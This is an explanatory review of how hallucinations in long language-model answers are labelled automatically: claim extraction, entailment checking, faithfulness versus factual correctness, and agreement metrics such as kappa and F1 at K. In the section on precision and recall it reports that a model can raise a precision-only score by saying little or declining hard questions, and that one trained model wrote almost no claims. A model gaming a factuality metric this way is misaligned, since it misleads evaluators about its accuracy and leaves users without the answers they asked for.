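# Automatic labelling of unsupported content in long and multi-turn answers from language models

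## What is being labelled: claims, evidence and support

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, so its answers are usually fluent whether or not they are right. Researchers use the word hallucination for content that is false or that the available evidence does not support. Finding such content by hand is slow and expensive. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have people check one short machine-written biography against Wikipedia. This has led to interest in automatic annotators, systems in which other models compare an answer with evidence and attach labels such as "supported" or "unsupported". What those labels mean depends on choices people make before running any model, especially how much text one label covers and whether a true statement that is missing from the evidence counts as an error.

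### Why one label is not enough

Take a short answer about the physicist Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 prize in Chemistry alone, while teaching at the Sorbonne. She died in 1935.

Suppose the evidence is a passage that gives Curie's birthplace, her years of birth and death (1867 and 1934) and both prizes, including the fact that she shared only the first. The passage doesn't mention the Sorbonne, the Paris university where she taught. The Sorbonne detail in the answer is therefore true but unsupported, and the death year in the answer is false.

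A claim is one statement from the answer, worded so that someone can check it on its own. The three sentences contain about seven claims, and five of them are supported. A single label of "wrong" would treat this answer the same as one that a model invented entirely. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, one with 66.7% of its claims supported and the other with 10%, which would both score zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

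Length makes this worse, because a yes-or-no label on a long text reflects its length as much as its accuracy. The ChatGPT biographies in that study averaged about 35 claims. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the rest, a 35-claim answer would have a 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, chance of containing no errors. For a conversation of five such answers, the chance would be about 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found more errors late in a biography, and suspect that early mistakes lead to later ones.

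In a conversation, the labeller must also decide whether earlier turns count as evidence. For example, a user might follow up by asking how old Curie was when she died, and get the reply "68". That fits the years in the previous answer, but she was 66. Existing datasets differ on whether earlier turns count, as *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) shows. DialogueNLI labels whether one utterance is consistent with another, while DiaHalu covers whole dialogues and checks them against both sources and world facts.

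### Answers, sentences, claims and spans

A label can apply to the whole answer, a sentence, a claim, or a span (a stretch of words in the answer). Labels on whole answers are good enough for filtering outputs or ranking models. As Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, these labels do not show where the error is or how much of the text it affects.

A sentence label can show that a sentence contains unsupported content without showing which of its claims are unsupported. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The middle sentence about Curie is also mixed. One solution is to add a label for partial failure. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has one for answers whose main point is right but whose added details are wrong. Min and colleagues avoided such labels because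 "partial" is subjective and annotators may disagree about it.

Labelling individual claims avoids giving one label to a mixture of supported and unsupported content. However, claims reword the answer instead of quoting it, and their number depends on how finely the answer is divided. "Born in Warsaw in 1867" can be one claim or two, and this count is the denominator in any percentage of supported claims. Spans keep the original words and show readers where to look, but their boundaries can reasonably be drawn in different places. For example, "1935", "in 1935" and "She died in 1935" can all mark the same mistake.

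Scores for different units are therefore not comparable, even when the metric has the same name. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with span labels, most earlier benchmarks either label only whole responses and sentences or label spans for a single task. A high published score therefore often shows only that a system can detect an error somewhere in a response or sentence.

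### Entailment, contradiction and neither

Annotators need a definition of support whatever unit they label, and the usual one is entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if people would typically infer the second from the first. The relation is directional. "Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" entails "Curie won a Nobel Prize", but the second does not entail the first.

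This standard is looser than logical proof. In one of their examples, the text describes a 1993 airport shootout that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair counts as entailment because the inference is very probable, even though he could have survived until 1994. The standard is strict, though, in requiring every part of the hypothesis to follow from the text. "Curie won the 1911 prize alone, while teaching at the Sorbonne" fails as a whole against the example passage, although the passage supports most of it.

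A premise may entail a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers to write examples of all three relations. Each worker saw a photo caption, such as one about two dogs running through a field, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption about the dogs, "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral (the usual term for neither entailed nor contradicted), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

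For about a tenth of the 570,000 pairs, four more people each chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. A true but unsupported claim like the Sorbonne one falls under neutral, the label on which people agreed least.

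Judging that two texts contradict each other also requires assuming that they describe the same event or person. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict only if they refer to the same boat. The death years 1934 and 1935 conflict because both texts concern the same Marie Curie and a person dies once. If the name were common and the web page were about somebody else, the two years would not conflict.

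Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on what background knowledge the reader may use. The guidelines for NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) allow background knowledge to help with an inference, but that knowledge must not establish the hypothesis without the text. In an example from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a document reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a "green jacket", and a summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament. Only someone who knows golf can connect the two. The paper has a separate category, Out-Dependent, for content that the document alone does not entail but the document plus outside knowledge does.

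The Sorbonne claim also fits that class, but NIST's rule would reject it, because outside knowledge alone is enough to support it. The rule would accept the Masters sentence, because the reader needs the document as well as outside knowledge. This disputed class is about as large as the undisputed errors, or larger. Among the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues annotated, about 9% were Out-Dependent, averaged over the models. Outright hallucinations were about 6% of sentences even for a strong model such as GPT-5.

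They use a further label, Ambiguous, for sentences that would get different labels depending on how they are read. The Curie answer is slightly ambiguous in this way. The phrase "while teaching at the Sorbonne" naturally applies only to the 1911 prize, but if it also covers the 1903 prize, the claim is false, since Curie began teaching there in 1906.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Two criteria now compete for the word hallucination. Faithfulness requires that a given source support everything in the answer. Factual correctness requires that nothing in it be false, whether or not the source mentions it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state both as formulas and test them on 900 human-labelled answers. In slightly simplified notation, write $a$ for the answer, $C(a)$ for the set of claims in it, $R$ for the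 reference (the evidence), $R \models c$ for "the reference supports claim $c$", $R \models \neg c$ for "the reference contradicts it" and $F(c)$ for "the claim is specific enough to check, and it is false". A value of 1 means hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in C(a):\; R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \exists\, c \in C(a):\; F(c) \;\text{ or }\; R \models \neg c$$

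An answer fails faithfulness if it contains a claim that the reference does not entail. It fails factual correctness if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim (a name, a date, a number) that is false. Vague statements and admissions of ignorance pass factual correctness unless they contradict the reference. An answer whose main point is correct still fails if it includes a false detail. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" fails as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

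Applied claim by claim, the criteria part company in one row of the Curie example:

| Claim | Relation to the passage | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | entailed | passes | passes |
| Curie was born in 1867 | entailed | passes | passes |
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | entailed | passes | passes |
| Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | entailed | passes | passes |
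| Nobody shared the 1911 prize with Curie | entailed | passes | passes |
| Curie was teaching at the Sorbonne in 1911 | neither | fails | passes |
| Curie died in 1935 | contradicted | fails | fails |

The answer as a whole fails both tests because of the death year. If it gave the correct year, 1934, it would be entirely true but still unfaithful.

As long as the reference is true and consistent, faithfulness is the stricter test. The reference does not support a claim that is false or that it contradicts, so every failure of factual correctness is also a failure of faithfulness. This may not hold when the reference contains a mistake. Qi and colleagues use the example of a news text that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988". A summary that copies the error is faithful although it is false, and one that corrects the error is unfaithful. Read literally, the second formula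 would also count the correction as a factual failure, because it contradicts the reference.

Which criterion is right depends on the task. A contract summary should contain only what is in the contract, but an answer to a general question can include extra details if they are true. The two criteria can be hard to separate in practice. Min and colleagues score a biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, which measures faithfulness to Wikipedia as a proxy for truth. When they examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI, they could identify seven as errors only by reading a whole page, often because a fact that should have been there was missing. Treating a missing fact as evidence of an error is reasonable for an encyclopedia article but would be absurd for a one-line reference answer. *HalluScore* adds to the confusion by using "faithfulness"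 to mean keeping to the role and question in the user's prompt.

### Measuring an annotator against people

To judge an automatic annotator, researchers compare its labels with careful human ones. Suppose people have labelled 100 claims and found 20 unsupported. The annotator flags 14 of those 20, and also 8 of the other 80:

| | Truly unsupported | Truly supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator flags as unsupported | 14 | 8 | 22 |
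| Annotator labels as supported | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two sets of labels agree on 14 + 72 of the 100 claims, so agreement (also called accuracy) is 86%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 14/22 or 0.64. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the annotator flags, 14/20 or 0.70. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the annotator labels as supported, 6/20 or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the annotator flags, 8/80 or 10%.

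Agreement of 86% sounds better than it is. An annotator that labelled everything "supported" would reach 80% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For the table, $p_e = 0.22 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.80 = 0.668$, which gives a kappa of about 0.58. For the annotator that always answers "supported", observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes a version in which each labeller tosses a fair coin, which sets $p_e$ at 0.5 and would raise kappa for the same table to 0.72.

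Kappa and precision also change with the share of unsupported claims, even if the annotator does not. If the annotator keeps the same two error rates but only 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it catches 35 of them and raises 95 false alarms. Agreement rises to 89%, while precision drops to 0.27 and kappa to 0.34. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends averaging the shares of each class that a labeller gets right. For the table, this average is (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80, whatever the share of unsupported claims. In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of the answers violated a rule. One labeller caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other answers, while a second caught only 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy.

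Their recommendation suits their purpose of comparing rates of misbehaviour across models. Someone who reviews the flags one by one will care more about precision. They also object that kappa measures consistency between labellers, when accuracy against the truth is what matters. That objection is fair where the truth is known. For hallucinations, though, the reference labels are usually another set of human judgements, so kappa between two people is still a useful indication of how far to trust them.

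### The steps of a typical annotator

Most annotators that work with claims follow roughly the same steps. The system splits the answer into claims, rewords each to stand alone, so that "She died in 1935" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1935", and drops material with nothing to check, such as an offer of further help. It then gathers evidence for each claim from a passage the user supplied, a fixed collection of documents or a web search. An auxiliary model, meaning one that did not write the answer, compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim. This model may be an entailment model, trained specifically to decide whether the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted for a verdict. The system then combines the labels into a score for the answer or marks the spans of text that the unsupported claims came from.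 Mistakes in early steps are hard to repair later. If the splitting step loses a claim, for example, the later steps never check it. Some systems skip steps by giving a judge the whole answer at once, or by comparing several answers to the same question instead of gathering outside evidence.

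## Splitting a long answer into claims that can be checked

To extract claims from the Curie answer, a system can first use ordinary software to separate its three sentences. A language model, prompted with instructions and a few worked examples, then separates the facts within each sentence. For the middle one, a first attempt might be:

- She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- She won the 1911 prize in Chemistry.
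- Nobody shared the 1911 prize with her.
- She was teaching at the Sorbonne.

These claims cannot be checked yet because "she" could be anyone, "the 1911 prize" could be any prize, and the last claim has lost its date. The next step restores the missing context, so the last claim becomes "Marie Curie was teaching at the Sorbonne in 1911". The extractor should also drop anything that evidence cannot settle. The Curie answer has no such content, but a closing sentence like "Her courage should inspire us all" should produce no claims. The Curie answer yields the seven claims in the earlier table, five of which are supported.

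### What each design repaired

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) established the approach of splitting an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did the splitting and left pronouns in place. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. This worked for FActScore because it checked every claim against one known Wikipedia article, but a web search for the same words would be unlikely to find Flaherty.

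SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues built in 2024 to check claims through Google searches, added two steps after splitting an answer into claims. A model first rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to the question to check. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, the relevance step removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one case, it discarded the construction dates of an Italian castle from an answer about beautiful castles. SAFE also kept FActScore's worked examples, which all came from biographies, and on other kinds of text it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better".

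Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, together with the times, places and other modifiers needed to identify it. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" would stay a single claim. The model receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can replace pronouns while it splits. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The setup favoured VeriScore, though, because annotators were told to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and SAFE ran without its relevance step.

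*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which handles ambiguity as a separate step. Claimify first removes unverifiable content from each sentence. It then checks whether the sentence has more than one reading and, if so, whether a group of readers would probably agree on the right one given the context. If they would, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit and splits it into claims. If they would not, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

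The Sorbonne phrase in the Curie answer, for example, is ambiguous. If Claimify classified it as a phrase that readers would disagree about, because it is unclear which prizes it covers, it would discard the claims about both Nobel Prizes along with the one about the Sorbonne. Claimify also puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see which words were not in the answer.

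Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same language model for each. One of them, DnD, splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt. To measure coverage, they used a model to list the separate details in each sentence and mark the verifiable ones.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details kept out |
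|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

VeriScore's claims are clean, but it misses almost half of what could be checked, a serious weakness that the preference study did not reveal. Claimify has the best balance, although its own designers measured this. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the automatic coverage labels.

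Even a short claim can mix supported and unsupported content. "Marie Curie died in 1935" is right that she died but wrong about the year. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called QASemConsistency. The method finds each predicate (a verb, or a noun such as "death" that describes an event) and writes one question-answer pair for each of its arguments, meaning the participants, times, places and causes. The Curie claim becomes "Who died? Marie Curie" and "When did someone die? In 1935", and only the second pair is unsupported.

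This produced 6.3 pairs per sentence, against 4.1 claims for FActScore. For 27% of predicates, the evidence supported some pairs but not others. Agreement between annotators was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of about 0.7 to 0.8. An earlier project that asked people to mark unsupported words reached 0.35. The automatic step is weaker, since the model that writes the pairs scored an F1 of 76% for verbs and 72% for nouns against human-written pairs.

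Smaller units do not always give a fairer score. In one example, a news summary states that a man died of measles, but the article says the cause was still unknown. The summary scores 1 out of 5 when split into FActScore's claims and 7 out of 12 when split into question-answer pairs. However, three of the five failed pairs have the same answer, "how he got the illness", with or without "to establish" before it, so one mistake counts three times.

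### How extraction errors change the label

Dropping a qualifier during extraction can make a false statement look supported or a true one look unsupported. Suppose the Curie answer had dated the physics prize to 1905. An extractor that wrote only "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize in Physics" would turn a false statement into a supported claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example of the opposite error, in which a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the annotator would reject the claim even though the original sentence was right.

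Restoring every detail would make claims long and hard to match with evidence, so one proposal is to restore only the context that affects the verdict. To test whether extracted claims already included that context, researchers had a model add as much context as possible to each claim, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine, so lost context remains a problem for every extractor they tested. Claimify had the lowest figures, but its lead was at most 1.5 percentage points.

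The language model that extracts the claims can also add facts from its training. If an answer gives the wrong year for Curie's death, the model might write 1934, the correct year, and the error would be gone before anyone checked the claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the model to copy claims exactly as stated, even if they are implausible or contradictory. *FIZZ* (2024), a system for checking summaries, filters out such additions by using an entailment model to find and delete any claim that the summary does not entail.

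Such a filter cannot recover a claim that the extractor missed. If "Marie Curie died in 1935" is missing from the list, the Curie answer's score rises from 5/7 (71%) to 5/6 (83%), and its only false statement goes unchecked. Some systems deliberately limit the number of claims they use. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses at most ten per answer, which is enough for the Curie example but would leave out most of a 35-claim biography.

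Repeated claims also distort the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one phrase about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the phrase is true, it counts four times. If an extractor added "Marie Curie won a prize" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" to the list of seven, the score would rise to 7/9 (78%) even though the answer had not changed.

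A harder problem is that true claims can add up to a false account. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia. One biography of Dick Hanley combined the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every claim, so FActScore gives the biography 100%, but the person it describes never existed. Chiang and Lee therefore group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check each group against a single person's page. This lowered scores by 8% to 16% for the models that mixed people up.

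An answer can also mislead by changing the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events and had a model retell them as though the new order were the true one. In one example, Mike's violence came before his breakup with Amy, but the shuffled version suggests that Amy's outing with John provoked the violence. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FActScore scored 50.45 at distinguishing unshuffled summaries from shuffled ones. The same language model scored 64 when it judged each summary as a whole. Adding an explicit check on the order of events helped, so relations between claims need their own check.

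### How finely to split

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start with the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides easily into one claim per state. It could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They decided not to score extractors on how small their claims were.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to keep both the detail and the context. Their system stores a central fact, such as France's population of 64.5 million, and attaches the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers. The model checks the fact and its qualifiers together but scores them separately, so a wrong year fails one unit out of three instead of the whole claim. The system also merges repeated units. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the average gap between the automatic and human scores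 was about 0.08, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 when a claim and its qualifiers passed or failed together. Since the human scores came from FActScore's small facts, this test probably favours small units.

Splitting is less useful when the text is already short. Liu and colleagues also tested claims that came with their evidence, and checking each claim whole beat all three splitting methods. With one model, the F1 was 86.2% for whole claims and 85.9% for the best splitting method. With another, it was 87.6% and 83.5%. Splitting did worse mainly because one rejected piece makes the whole claim count as unsupported. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported pieces, and its errors are independent, it will reject a fully supported claim with five pieces about 23% of the time.

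How a system splits claims matters, as well as how finely it splits them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested a scheme that forces each claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how). In the worst case, this was 27.6 percentage points less accurate than asking a model directly. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained was at most 7.4 points less accurate. A short claim may have nothing for the "why" slot, and the fixed scheme then produces vague fragments that evidence cannot confirm or refute.

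Evidence also has to match the parts of a split claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses real claims with human-collected evidence for each part. Splitting improved the final verdicts when each part came with its own evidence and a reliable label. With coarser evidence or noisy labels, splitting could make no difference or make the verdicts worse. Long answers still need some splitting, but these results are a reason not to split further than the evidence and the checker can support.

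### Checking extraction by hand

People who check extraction by hand have to look for missing facts as well as read the extracted claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors did both for 15 answers. Of the 410 extracted claims, only one misrepresented its answer, and 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own. The two authors concluded that the extraction was highly reliable.

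Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, counted wrong claims and missing facts separately in a larger sample. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract 98,020 claims from the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Two graduate students, one the study's first author, independently checked every claim from 100 randomly chosen overviews and noted any facts the extractor had missed. The students agreed closely on which claims were wrong (Cohen's kappa 0.85), then settled their differences.

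Of the extractor's 1,379 claims, 24 (1.7%) were wrong. None of the 24 misstated the overview. Twelve could not stand alone, eight described a source instead of the world, and four contained more than one statement. The extractor also missed 273 facts, so it found only 83.2% of the facts it should have found. It missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 overviews, but produced a wrong claim in only 15.

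The study's main result is that the cited pages do not support 11.0% of claims, but that rate covers only the facts that the extractor found. If the missing sixth of the facts were unsupported at the same rate, the figure would not change. If 20% of them were unsupported, the true rate would be about 12.5%. Nobody checked the missing facts against the sources, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 11.0%.

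### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Once each claim has a label, the simplest score is the share that the evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, write this precision and two related measures in terms of $T$, the number of claims in the answer, $S$, the number supported, and $K$, the number of supported claims expected from a full answer:

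$$P=\frac{S}{T}\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

If no claims are supported, $F_1@K$ is 0. Recall here measures whether the answer says enough, not how many unsupported claims an annotator flags.

FActScore measures only precision, which rewards short answers. A model can raise its score by stating the one fact it is surest of and stopping, since errors become more common later in a biography. It can also raise its score by declining hard questions, because FActScore leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

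SAFE introduced $F_1@K$ to penalise answers that say too little. The table applies it to the Curie answer, to a one-sentence answer and to an imaginary long answer with 20 supported claims out of 40:

| Answer | S | T | Precision | F1 at K = 5 | F1 at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| The Curie answer | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
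| The long answer | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but the lowest F1. The Curie answer has the highest F1 when K is 5, but the long answer, half of which is unsupported, has the highest when K is 10. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing those other models could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

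They also found in practice that precision favoured short answers when they trained one language model with five methods meant to make it more factual. After training with one of these methods, FAITH, the model wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims. It had the highest precision of the group, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its recall was 0.02 against 0.47, and its F1 was the lowest. On a set of general questions, FAITH's precision was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out. The number of claims is also unstable, because repeated runs of VeriScore often extract different lists from the same answer.

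Recall at K counts supported claims regardless of their importance or relevance. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Enough minor facts about her childhood would give it full recall. Off-topic facts also count, so a model can raise its score by adding them. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision for the models that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. As with SAFE, the relevance filter was too strict. Where two human reviewers agreed with each other, they agreed with only 55% of its removals, so the real drop is probably smaller.

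## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim: entailment models and judges

Once a system has a claim and some evidence, it has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. This is easy when the claim is "Marie Curie died in 1935" and the evidence is a short passage that gives the year as 1934. It is harder when the source is several pages long, or when the claim follows only from combining two sentences that are far apart. Annotators use either an entailment model, which returns scores, or a judge, which writes a verdict.

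### Turning a score into a label

An entailment model takes the evidence as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. For two of the Curie claims, a good model might return these made-up numbers:

| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
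| Marie Curie was teaching at the Sorbonne in 1911 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The system then compares each claim's entailment probability with a threshold, usually 0.5. It labels the Warsaw claim "supported" because its probability is above the threshold, and the Sorbonne claim "unsupported" because its probability is below it.

Many checkers do not distinguish contradiction from neutral. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) merged the two because contradictions were rare in its data. This is enough for testing faithfulness, but a system also needs the contradiction probability to tell a contradicted claim from one that the source does not mention. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) subtracts the larger of the entailment and contradiction scores from 1. For the Sorbonne claim this gives 0.94, a sign that the source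 neither supports nor contradicts it.

Raising the threshold lowers the false support rate and raises the false alarm rate. Someone with labelled examples can choose the threshold that works best for their kind of text. The choice has a limited effect in practice because most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, as Tang and colleagues found. A score of 0.97 can't be assumed to mean that the label is right 97% of the time unless somebody has checked the scores against human labels.

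### Cutting up long sources

Entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, like the photo captions described earlier. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Even short documents could cause trouble. In one example, a document has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. When the model compared the two texts whole, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. When it compared them sentence by sentence, it gave these entailment scores:

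| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The last summary sentence now stands out, because nothing in the document scores above 0.04 for it. This is the standard repair for long sources: cut the source into passages $D_1, D_2, \ldots$, score the claim $c$ against each, and keep the highest score,

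$$s(c)=\max_j E(D_j,c)$$

where $E$ is the entailment probability. SummaC then averages the highest scores to get one score for the summary, here 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 would pass that summary, so an annotator that wants to find the bad sentence has to apply the threshold to each sentence before averaging.

The repair fails when the support is spread over two passages. Suppose one passage reports Curie's physics prize and another reports her chemistry prize. The claim "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences" follows from the two together, but each passage alone might score only 0.1. The highest score is then 0.1, and the annotator rejects a claim that the source fully supports. Joining the passages would fix this but bring back the problem of long premises. Tang and colleagues did not need to join documents for any dataset they studied, but they say those datasets do not require combining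 widely separated evidence. Good scores on them therefore don't show that a checker can do this.

Keeping the highest score also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly gives a high score to 1% of irrelevant passages, and these errors are independent, an unsupported claim has about a 40% chance of passing when the source has 50 passages. Laban and colleagues knew that extreme scores were unreliable, so they built a second version of SummaC that uses all the scores. It sorts the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bins and learns how to weight the bins. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of labelled summaries, 5 points higher than earlier methods. However, when Tang and colleagues later tested both versions on newer text with a fixed threshold, the simple version scored 67.9% and the trained one 62.1%.

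### Specialised checkers

Later checkers improved mainly through better training data. To compare them, Tang and colleagues put together LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten existing datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from language models, and the documents include news, interviews, meetings and web pages. The collection now has eleven datasets. The score is the balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets, so 50 is guessing. These are the scores on the original ten:

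| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version (2021) | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9 |
| Entailment model from TRUE (2022) | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 |
| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, as a prompted judge | not published | none for this task | 75.3 |

TRUE, a study by Honovich and colleagues, re-evaluated ways of checking factual consistency. Its model is by far the largest specialised checker in the table but has the lowest score, probably because ordinary entailment data contains few of the errors that language models make. AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues, was trained on several kinds of dataset to score how well one text agrees with another. MiniCheck scored higher than AlignScore with less than a hundredth of the training examples.

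About 14,000 of MiniCheck's training examples are synthetic, and GPT-4 wrote them so that no single sentence would be enough to support the claim. For the claim "Marie Curie died in France", GPT-4 would write two sentences that support it only together, such as "Curie died at the Sancellemoz sanatorium" and "Sancellemoz is in the French Alps", and then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the sentences gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. The model is therefore trained on the same claim with both labels and has to learn which details matter. A second method starts from real documents, uses GPT-4 to summarise part of each, and deletes sentences one at a time to find which facts lose their support. The other 21,000 examples come from ANLI, an entailment dataset designed to be difficult for models.

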